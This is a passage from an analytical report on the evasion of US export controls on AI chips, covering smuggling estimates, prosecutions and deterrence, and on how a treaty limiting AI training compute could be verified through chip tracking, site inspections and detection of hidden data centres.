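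The remote-access rule shows that the line between avoidance and violation can move. Since 19 November 2026, a supplier has needed a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), and data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. The rule can also apply to chips installed years ago if the owner starts using them for a restricted customer, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

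BIS also maintains that supplying this kind of computing to China has been illegal since 2023. National Law Review mocks the claim, which would turn three years of what looked like legal avoidance into violations. WilmerHale notes that BIS had earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently on the premise that it needed new legal authority to regulate such services. A company accused over a 2024 contract could therefore argue that BIS itself had said in its guidance that the business was lawful. If the courts agree that BIS lacks the authority, parts of the new rule may fail as well.

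The new rule still permits some avoidance. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts the rule's threshold for "large amounts" at the maximum computing power of about 750 H100s. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 750 H100s would take about a year to perform 10²⁵ operations, the point at which the House version of the Sanders–Casar bill would begin to apply. The leading developers use far more than that, so the threshold keeps Chinese tenants well short of the frontier but still allows them to do serious AI work.

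### Feasibility as a matter of degree

People can evade almost any law, so the more useful questions are how much of the restricted result evaders can get, how soon, at what cost, and for how long before anyone notices.

Even a small number of chips may be enough to defeat a law's purpose. One of the smaller American prosecutions involved 1,776 H100s that probably reached China. If a single buyer had put them all in one cluster running at 40 per cent of peak speed, the chips could have performed 10²⁵ operations in about five and a half months. That cluster would be a negligible share of the world's computing, but it would matter a great deal if the law were meant to stop anyone from ever training a system with that many operations.

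According to Epoch AI, the indictment in the largest case describes diversion of the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, starting in April 2025, soon after it became available. A *Financial Times* investigation covering the following months found that the B200 was widely available on China's grey market and had become the most sought-after model there.

Epoch AI estimates that diverted chips resell for perhaps 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and Nvidia says it provides no support for diverted systems. In October 2026 a blacklisted Chinese university with close links to the military paid about $123,000 for two H200s, or more than $60,000 each, according to Business Today. Such prices may be manageable for a purchase that small, but they could be a serious burden on a laboratory that wants a hundred thousand chips.

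The time before discovery varies widely. Prosecutors say one smuggling operation ran for about seven months, from October 2024 until its organiser's arrest in May 2025. They say another began around October 2023, but they did not announce charges until March 2026. That interval overstates how long the operation went unnoticed, because BIS had put a hold on some of the shipments long before the indictment became public.

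A rule can restrict access to a technology even when some people evade it. The high prices are evidence of this, since nobody would pay double for something that was easy to get. Leland Miller, of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, similarly told Axios that such smuggling would not occur without "an enormous desperation" for advanced chips in the Chinese technology industry. Axios' *AI chip smuggling signals strong Chinese demand* also quotes the industry's opposing case, that China has comparable technology of its own and that American firms should be free to compete there. But if China did have comparable technology, large-scale smuggling would be hard to explain.

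Some attempts fail. In court records from March 2026, US authorities alleged that three people had tried in October 2023 to buy 750 servers for $170 million, 600 of them containing restricted chips. According to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026), one company's compliance checks stopped the purchase, and a later order for 500 servers also failed. Estimates of smuggling rarely include such failures because they count the chips that got through.

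### Estimates of the smuggling

Epoch AI produced the most detailed estimate in April 2026. It modeled the same quantity in two ways, first as chips diverted from legitimate supply chains and then as chips resold to buyers in China. The two results should roughly match, because every smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

The diversion model starts from a database of public allegations from 2024 and 2025, excluding attempts known to have failed. These allegations add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. About 90 per cent of that capacity comes from two cases, one concerning servers from the American manufacturer Supermicro and the other concerning Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore. Epoch AI reduces the total to allow for false or exaggerated allegations and for chips that never arrived, then increases it to allow for smuggling that neither journalists nor prosecutors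 have reported.

The increase depends on a guess about the detection rate, the share of diverted capacity that has come to light. Epoch AI's main text gives a 90 per cent interval of 10 to 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, but a footnote gives 10 to 60 per cent, with a median of 24.5 per cent. Neither range comes from data on chips, and Epoch AI relied partly on research into other crimes, which suggests that about 25 per cent of tax evasion and 33 per cent of corporate fraud is detected.

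A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this guess matters. Suppose that three-quarters of the alleged Supermicro capacity and half of the alleged Megaspeed capacity reached China, which are the midpoints of the ranges Epoch AI used. Applying its 80 per cent allowance for accuracy to the whole database then leaves about 150,000 H100-equivalents. The total depends on the detection rate as follows:

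| Share of diversion detected | Implied total, in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full diversion model gives a median of about 530,000, with a 90 per cent interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The discrepancy between its two ranges therefore affects the low end of the estimate but has little effect on the median.

The resale model works from the Chinese side, multiplying the number of grey-market dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. Epoch AI assumed there were between 38 and 150 dealers in 2024, and widened this to between 20 and 200 for 2025 because journalists had published fewer counts for that year. It assumed a dealer usually sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year, and allowed for larger sellers during the months when the H20 was unavailable. Some buyers import chips without a dealer,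 so Epoch AI scaled the result up, assuming that dealers handle about 82 per cent of the trade. The median estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI then averaged the two models, giving more weight to the diversion model. The combined median is 660,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total computing capacity and about 3 per cent of the world's. The low end would be about a fifth of China's capacity and the high end more than half, based on Epoch AI's figures for lawful imports and domestic production.

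The combined interval is narrower than either model's own. Averaging narrows the interval when the two models' errors are independent, but these models share several cases and some press reports. If the press exaggerated the trade, both models' estimates would be too high. The true uncertainty is probably somewhat wider than the published interval.

Two earlier estimates came out lower. CNAS estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. It put their share of the training capacity that China acquired that year at between 1 and 40 per cent, with a median of 10 per cent. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, Aqib Zakaria, extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. Epoch AI compared all three in H100-equivalents, with 90 per cent intervals:

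| Period | Earlier estimate | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | CNAS: 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | ChinaTalk: 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | ChinaTalk: 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Much of the difference comes from the analysts' assumptions about which chips were smuggled. Epoch AI's count of chips for the two years is about 23 per cent higher than the earlier estimates combined, but its figure for computing capacity is about 47 per cent higher, because it assumed that more of the chips were new and powerful. The broad agreement between the estimates is also weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI took the structure of its resale model, and several of the numbers in it, from CNAS.

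Documented purchases come to roughly $15 million, far below the billions of dollars that Epoch AI's estimate implies. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records, trade data and company registers. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. It also identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, since it counted only chips that the records mention explicitly. The difference between the documented total and Epoch AI's estimate comes from a few very large allegations and the assumed detection rate.

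More allegations have appeared since April. According to Business Today, the Chinese company Shanghai Century Litong allegedly helped move $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China, perhaps 240,000 of them. That would be more than all the chips in Epoch AI's database. Nobody has proved the allegation, and some of the chips may overlap with those in the Megaspeed case, so they can't simply be added to the total.

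None of these estimates covers computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. Epoch AI left it out because American rules then generally permitted it. Its estimate of 660,000 therefore covers only violations, and evasion in the wider sense must be larger. Counting the H20 as avoidance adds about 220,000 H100-equivalents.

### What prosecutors have alleged and proved

The Supermicro case is by far the largest. In March 2026 the Justice Department charged three men: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a contractor. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 as part of a scheme to supply China. According to The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*, the indictment gives a specific figure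 for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when at least about $510 million worth of servers allegedly went to China. The indictment also says that most of the servers the defendants had the Southeast Asian company order went there, so Epoch AI assumed that $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion worth was diverted. News reports often describe the whole $2.5 billion as diverted.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate the export controls and obstruction of justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea does not prove the charges against the other two men, or that all $2.5 billion worth of servers reached China. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is a fugitive, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*,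 which gave Liaw's trial date as 2 November 2026. *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (Patel, 2026) reports that the trial has since moved to March 2027, though this seems to rest on a single report. Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro itself, which has dismissed Sun and cut ties with the other two.

Prosecutors have proved more in a smaller case, Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) reported that the local US attorney called it the first conviction for diverting AI hardware and said investigators had kept about $100 million worth of further chips from going overseas. Prosecutors also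 charged two other businessmen, Benlin Yuan and Fanyue "Tom" Gong, but those charges were still unproven when the department announced the case.

The $160 million probably includes chips that never reached China. Epoch AI counts only 1,776 H100s from the case as having arrived, based on Hsu's plea agreement. They would have been worth about $44 million at roughly $25,000 each, the price implied by Epoch AI's figures for other cases.

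On the day of the announcement, President Trump said that the United States would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of the chips Hsu had smuggled, to approved customers in China (Arnold & Porter, *DOJ Announces Shutdown of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, 2025). Hsu's exports were still crimes, because he had no licence. But the timing suggests that the harm the government saw in an H200 reaching China depended a good deal on who received it and on what terms.

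Other cases are much smaller or less advanced. According to Gerut, prosecutors in Florida told a court that one scheme sent 400 of the older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025, and that investigators had stopped two further attempts. Singapore charged three people with fraud in early 2025 over transactions worth $390 million, which news reports linked to Nvidia chips. Taiwan has indicted nine people over B300 chips. American authorities have arrested the head of a California technology company on suspicion of smuggling servers worth $300 million.

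Megaspeed has faced a trade restriction but no conviction. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List, along with a Singapore unit of the Chinese company Alibaba and five other firms. Firms on the list need a licence to buy controlled American technology. Eastland and Diaz report in *US blacklists Megaspeed, firm at centre of Nvidia chip-smuggling probe* that the department cited a significant risk that the firms were, or would become, involved in diverting chips. That is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, and Alibaba has denied ever diverting restricted chips.

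Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, argued that the listing would have essentially no effect on Megaspeed's purchases because it lacked a designation covering chips made abroad. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* disagrees, noting that other rules already cover advanced chips wherever they are made and that officials now refuse Megaspeed licences by default.

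Nvidia disputes reports that its chips are being smuggled. For years it insisted there was no evidence of smuggling, according to a critic quoted by Axios. More recently it has said it investigated earlier allegations of diversion and found no evidence for them. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) reported that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Bloomberg in October 2026 that the company had counted every chip deployed at Megaspeed.

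Huang's statement may be true and still not show whether chips were smuggled. According to reporting that Epoch AI quotes, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, while Nvidia found servers at Megaspeed's sites containing the equivalent of about 86,000. Nvidia could have counted every deployed chip and still not know where the other 50,000 were. They might have been in storage, in transit or in China, so Epoch AI allowed that anywhere from none to all of them were smuggled.

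Nvidia also has an interest in the answer. Customers headquartered in China brought in $7.9 billion, about 8 per cent of its revenue, in the three months to late July 2026, and Huang had lobbied successfully for looser controls. He resigned in November amid questions about his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. Observer notes that nobody has accused him or Nvidia of illegal sales. While he was away, Nvidia set up a committee to oversee its compliance with export controls (Bonifacic, 2026, *NVIDIA Establishes Export Control Committee Following Jensen Huang Resignation*).

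Sun's and Hsu's guilty pleas are strong evidence that smuggling takes place. But Hsu's plea covers fewer than 2,000 chips known to have reached China, and Sun's does not establish how many were smuggled. The claim that smugglers have supplied a third of China's computing capacity still rests on allegations and modelling.

### The penalty needed to deter a seller

The profits from smuggling help to show how severe a penalty would have to be to stop it. Suppose that a seller makes half the list price as profit on each undetected sale, and let *p* be the chance that the authorities punish the seller for it. A punished seller loses the profit and pays a penalty *F*, measured as a multiple of the list price. The expected gain from a sale is then 0.5 × (1 − *p*), and the expected loss is *p* × *F*. The two are equal when

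*F* = 0.5 × (1 − *p*) / *p*.

Any larger penalty makes the sale not worth the risk for someone who cares only about money. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could reach double the list price. The profit before expenses would then equal the list price, and the penalty needed to deter the sale would double.

| Chance of punishment | Penalty if profit is half the list price | Penalty if profit is the full list price |
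|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.5 times the price | 9 times |
| 25% | 1.5 times | 3 times |
| 80% | 0.125 times | 0.25 times |

Raising the chance of punishment from 10 to 25 per cent reduces the required penalty by two-thirds, so a government that struggles to impose huge fines may do better to catch more people.

In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million civil penalty against Applied Materials, a maker of chip-factory equipment, for illegally shipping $126 million worth of goods to China. If every smuggler were fined twice the value of the goods, as here, the expected gain would fall to zero once the chance of punishment reached 20 per cent, or 33 per cent at the higher rate of profit. But Applied Materials is a large company with assets to seize. A small trader may be unable to pay, and for individuals the main threat is prison, which the formula leaves out. The most serious charge in the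 Supermicro case carries up to 20 years in prison.

The formula also treats each sale separately, but catching a repeat offender often exposes earlier sales. Suppose a seller makes ten sales, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of leading to punishment. The chance that at least one leads to punishment is about 65 per cent. If the authorities can then take the profits from all ten sales and penalise each one, the penalty needed per sale falls from 4.5 times the price to about 0.27 times.

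Epoch AI's detection rate estimates how much diverted computing capacity has appeared in public allegations, including those made only by journalists, so it should not be used in this formula as the chance of punishment. A news report may never lead to charges, and defendants may flee, as Chang did, or win at trial. The rate also measures capacity instead of people, so one huge case can raise it while hundreds of small traders remain unknown. CNAS observes that China's long history of smuggling American technology has rarely led to criminal or civil penalties, which suggests the chance of punishment has usually been well below the chance of detection.

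The chance of punishment also varies with where a seller lives. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, according to Epoch AI, so dealers there have little to fear from American prosecutors unless they travel. If their chance of punishment is 1 per cent, the penalty would have to be 49.5 times the list price to deter them.

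## Enforcing a rule on hardware

American controls on AI chips work mainly at the point of sale. Once a lawful buyer in Malaysia has received a server, the US government has no reliable way to learn that someone has moved it elsewhere. A worldwide limit on AI would require much more, because inspectors would have to know where the chips are, and what they are computing, for as long as the chips work. Researchers have designed such a system in some detail, but most of it has not been built.

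### Why rules aim at chips

Regulators would ideally forbid dangerous abilities and leave harmless ones alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's organisation. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit an AI's abilities, but nobody can reliably predict them before it is trained, so their draft limits the computation used in training, and therefore the chips that perform it.

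Chips are well suited to inspection because they are physical, expensive and specialised. Unlike a file of model weights, a chip can be in only one place, and it needs electricity and gives off heat.

A rule can also reach chips before anyone buys them, because their supply has several chokepoints, stages with so few producers that a rule applied there reaches nearly everyone. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on silicon. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging step that joins them to fast, high-bandwidth memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make that memory.

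Several governments have authority over this chokepoint, which gives each of them power. The Match Act, a bill before the US Congress, would restrict the chipmaking equipment that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China. Eastland writes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that American officials would first negotiate with allies and then impose the controls on foreign companies anyway. ASML has good reason to resist, because it expects about 20 per cent of its revenue this year to come from China.

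*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the enforcement of a hardware limit into three tasks. Inspectors must stop monitored sites from breaking the rules, keep new chips from escaping control, and find chips already hidden. For each task, the paper looks for an enforcement breaking point, the size of violation below which the measures stop working. It covers only specialised AI chips and considers only whether enforcement is technically possible, leaving aside law, commerce and sovereignty.

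### Keeping monitored sites within the rules

The first task begins at a data centre that its owner has declared, where Koopmanschap and Barten would station inspectors, install tamper-proof cameras, and measure power use and network traffic. Inspectors would also rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. If they still had doubts, they could switch off the chips and keep checking that the chips stayed off or, as a last resort, shut down the whole site.

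Inspectors can check for a forbidden training run without watching every calculation. In what Scher and Thiergart call "compute accounting", a site records what its chips do and shows that too few chip-hours are unexplained for such a run. At a site with 10,000 H100s, accounting for 90 per cent of the work would not be enough. The site has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so 720,000 would remain unexplained. A run of 10²⁴ operations, the threshold above which the MIRI draft forbids training, takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40 per cent of peak speed.

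*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle catch a violation on its own. The scheme draws on 18 interviews with experts and is designed for operations that use thousands of chips for several months.

| Layer | How it would expose a violation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of what it has run | Technical problems remain unsolved, and insecure chips may need replacing |
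| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips and compare it with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Power meters and similar devices indicate how much work the site did, and a trusted computer repeats samples of it | Somebody must build the trusted computers and solve several technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in return for protection or reward | Success depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
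| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | States gather their own evidence | Other countries can't easily check it |

Several imperfect layers can together catch most violations. If each layer missed half of all violations, and the failures were independent, all six together would miss fewer than 2 per cent. But a government that breaks a treaty is likely to undermine several layers at once. For example, it could frighten its engineers into silence, which would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

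Baker and colleagues think attackers could probably defeat the on-chip and off-chip layers until researchers have done substantial further work. The layers that rely on people are closer to ready, though nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they examined needed years of development. They were more hopeful about a secure processor that sits beside an AI chip and checks its activity. They thought developers could probably design and test one version in under two years and fit it to existing chips.

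They also favoured limits on the connections between groups of chips. Training across several groups requires the chips to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a finished model answering questions in text sends out very little. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow external one could therefore still serve users but would help little with a larger training run. Developers could probably build this with small changes to existing equipment.

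A year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress on secure features inside chips, and still thought good ones were two to five years away. For now, inspectors would have to stand in for most of the technology, so the system would depend less on inventions and more on governments' willingness to let foreigners into their data centres.

Koopmanschap and Barten find no breaking point for this task, because inspectors monitor each chip and smaller violations do not in themselves make a chip harder to monitor. Smaller violations do make monitoring more expensive, because more sites are capable of them. The finding assumes that inspectors can deal with older chips that lack built-in security, but whether they can is an open question.

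Good monitoring does not stop a government that decides to break the rules openly. A state could expel the inspectors and start training, and if it had 10,000 H100s, other countries would have only about a month to respond before it reached 10²⁵ operations. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if countries dismantled their chips and chip factories, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild them. Their proposal keeps the chips so that people can go on using existing AI systems, and relies on strong verification and the will to enforce the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten do not say what should happen after a violation is detected.

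### Keeping new chips under control

Inspectors would follow each new chip from the factory through testing and packaging to a monitored data centre. Officials would normally refuse transfers outside the system, and any factory that inspectors could not track would have to stop production. Under the MIRI draft, owners would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips and wait for approval. Officials would treat a broken chip as working until they had certified its destruction.

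Enforcing a rule on hardware requires the cooperation of the few places that make the chips, especially Taiwan. Taiwan's disputed status makes it awkward to include in a treaty, but Scher and colleagues point to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a precedent. Taiwan is not a party to that treaty, but it accepts inspections of its nuclear facilities through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

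According to Koopmanschap and Barten, nobody can say at what number of chips tracking and transfer controls would fail. Control over factories is more fragile. Nobody today could secretly build a plant that makes frontier AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. If breaking the rule took fewer and simpler chips, a secret factory would become more realistic. But it would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so the search for hidden data centres would fail first.

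This is too optimistic about tracking. No tracking system is perfect, and the losses it can tolerate depend on how many chips a violation requires. The world had about 20.2 million frontier AI chips by the count the paper uses. If one in a thousand went missing, somebody could have about 20,000, enough for two clusters of 10,000 or two hundred clusters of 100. To keep total losses below 100 chips, inspectors would have to lose fewer than one in 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 made up about 3 per cent of world capacity, with hardly any tracking in place. A proper system should do far better, but nobody has tested whether it could do thousands of times better.

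### Finding hidden chips

Inspectors can't track chips from the factory if they were already in use when a treaty began. Most owners would presumably declare these chips, and investigators would have to find the rest using company documents, sales records, building permits, informants, satellites and electricity data.

Paper records show much more about who owns chips than about where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips, or 78 per cent, to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners. A separate Epoch AI project located sites that held 15 per cent of the world total. It looked only for very large data centres and used only public sources, so an intelligence agency should be able to find many more.

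The paper guesses that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for. It treats this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster, but the bound is very loose. At about a kilowatt per chip, a million chips in one place would draw a gigawatt. A more realistic worry is that they could be split among a hundred sites of 10,000 each.

Analysts mostly identify data centres in satellite images by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents uses about 10 megawatts and might occupy only 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual on such a small building. A site with 1,000 can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket. A site with 100 fits in a shipping container and has no distinctive features on the outside. Its power use isn't distinctive either, because millions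 of commercial customers in the United States use similar amounts.

Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably find data centres above about 10 MW. This figure rests on one open study, in which the researcher Joshua Clymer tested a program that classifies satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four smaller ones, which used 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample included no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the study doesn't show whether the program would find a site of 5 or 8 MW. A government with better images might also find smaller sites than an outside researcher can.

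Even a successful search produces a long list of candidates. One estimate the paper cites is that there are between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 MW. Large cryptocurrency mines and some factories also use a steady 10 MW or more. Inspectors could visit a thousand suspicious buildings, but they could not visit every building that has an ordinary air conditioner.

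These findings assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. Researchers have only begun to study particular kinds of concealment. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that underwater sites are a less likely way to hide computing than underground or disguised sites on land.

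Scher and colleagues are somewhat more confident. They expect sites of 10,000 chips to be relatively easy to find, are unsure about 1,000, and think the search may become quite difficult below 100. They are more confident partly because they count on each country's own police and regulators, who can demand sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. This should work well against a private company hiding chips from its government, but badly if the government itself is hiding them, when other countries must fall back on intelligence, informants and inspections at short notice.

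On either account, the search for hidden chips is the first of the three tasks to fail as violations get smaller. Scher and Thiergart had already advised governments to concentrate on tracking chips, because secret data centres may be hard to detect and several modest sites can increasingly work together as one. If tracking worked, governments would need to find hidden chips only once, at the start, since hidden sites could get no new ones. The MIRI draft gives countries 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them into declared facilities.

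### What the MIRI draft's thresholds require

The MIRI draft treaty bans any training run above 10²⁴ operations and requires American and Chinese inspectors at the site to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It caps further training of models that existed before the treaty at 10²³ operations. Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) in one cluster must keep them in a declared facility.

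These are low limits. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which was close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by the middle of that year. The treaty would let people keep using those models. Scher and colleagues set the ban below the level they think dangerous, partly because nobody knows exactly where the danger begins and partly to leave a margin for better training methods. They call all the numbers best guesses.

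The limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on training. Under the draft's fairly favourable assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a small undeclared cluster could therefore do some work that ought to be monitored, but a forbidden training run would be impractically slow.

Other proposals would ban training only at much higher levels. Of those that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one sets its ban at 10²⁵ operations and two set theirs at 10²⁷. The choice largely determines how small a site inspectors must be able to find, as a calculation for a month-long run at 40 per cent of peak speed shows:

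| Training banned above | H100s needed to reach it in a month | Prospects of finding an undeclared site that large |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | About 1,000 | Doubtful |
| 10²⁵ operations | About 10,000 | Good, unless the owner hides it well |
| 10²⁷ operations | About 1 million | Very good |

A slower run would need fewer chips, so some of the training that the MIRI draft bans could take place in a building too small for satellites to pick out. Proposals with higher thresholds are easier to enforce, but they permit systems trained with up to a thousand times as many operations. If a system trained with 10²⁶ operations could be catastrophic, a ban that starts at 10²⁷ would still allow it, however well inspectors enforce the ban.

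### How fast enforcement gets harder

Any fixed threshold becomes less effective over time because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. Other published estimates are sixfold, 16-fold or even 60-fold a year.

Suppose that some dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips today, and that the compute it needs falls by a factor of *r* each year. With the same chips and the same training time, it will take 10,000 / *r*ᵗ chips after *t* years. The number of years until it takes only *N* chips is then

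*t* = ln(10,000 / *N*) / ln *r*.

For 100 chips, this is ln 100 / ln *r*. The table also gives the time until the task takes 1,000 chips, where detection becomes doubtful, and 16, the size that the MIRI draft allows people to keep outside declared sites:

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years until 1,000 chips suffice | Years until 100 suffice | Years until 16 suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.9 |
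| 6 times | 1.3 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 16 times | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| 60 times | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.6 |

Governments would have about four years at the slowest rate, and little more than a year at the fastest, before a container's worth of chips was enough to break the rule. Four years might be enough time to negotiate a treaty and make it work.

The starting point of 10,000 chips is only an example. If the dangerous ability took 100,000 chips today, every figure would rise by 2.1 years at the slowest rate of progress and by about seven months at the fastest. Better chips would shorten the times, because the same computing would fit in a smaller building. Progress may also come in jumps, which could happen with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, which equals nearly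 two years of progress at threefold a year.

These calculations all assume that the treaty has no effect on research, which seems unlikely. People discover better training methods partly by trying them, and researchers can see the value of some methods only in large runs, which the treaty would forbid. Investors would also have less reason to pay for the work if nobody could sell the resulting systems. The MIRI draft also restricts the research itself, on the grounds that better methods would otherwise undo the limits on hardware.

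AI methods could still become more efficient under limits on hardware. A developer who can't get more chips has a stronger reason to use each one well. DeepSeek came close to the leading models with comparatively little computing while American chip controls were in force, though this does not prove that the controls made it more efficient. Researchers could also continue with small runs that the treaty permits. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems able to do much of the work of AI research could find more efficient methods even if hardware stayed scarce, which is one reason they want a halt before such systems exist.

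A treaty that stopped large training runs would probably slow the fall in compute needs, but there is no good estimate of how much. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the question to future work. The benefit would depend heavily on the starting rate. If a restriction halved the pace of progress, all the times in the table would double. The number of chips needed would then take more than eight years to drop from 10,000 to 100 if the starting rate were a threefold annual fall, but only a little more than two years if it were sixtyfold.

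Current American chip controls are almost no guide to whether restricting hardware would slow the worldwide improvement in AI methods. They were never likely to slow it, because they deny hardware to developers in some countries but leave the largest laboratories elsewhere free to experiment.

### Enforcement in the United States today

No government yet runs anything like the system in these proposals. The closest equivalent is BIS's enforcement of American export controls. BIS must police a worldwide trade in chips with what the CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for chip tracking, calls "limited resources". The group argues that without chip tracking, BIS must choose between restricting exports broadly, which pushes buyers towards Chinese chips, and allowing them generously, which makes smuggling easier.

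Congress has looked for ways to give BIS more information. In May 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, which would create a programme at BIS to reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The programme resembles one of the six verification layers and needs no new technology.

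In a location check, a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes four milliseconds, the chip can be at most 400 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area. Network delays make the chip appear farther away than it is, which is one reason the method gives only a rough position.

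Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, report that early versions of chip location checks are accurate to a few hundred miles. That is precise enough to show that a server sold to Malaysia was running in Beijing, but it could leave doubt about a server in northern Vietnam, close to the Chinese border. The method also depends on a secret key inside each chip, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting that key the main security problem.

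The specialists Tang and Tran consulted saw location checks as a way for BIS to decide where to look first, by concentrating on chips that appear in an unexpected country or stop responding. The checks would also raise a smuggler's chance of getting caught, though the specialists did not expect them to prevent all diversion. Some honest owners would come under suspicion, for instance when a server lost its connection.

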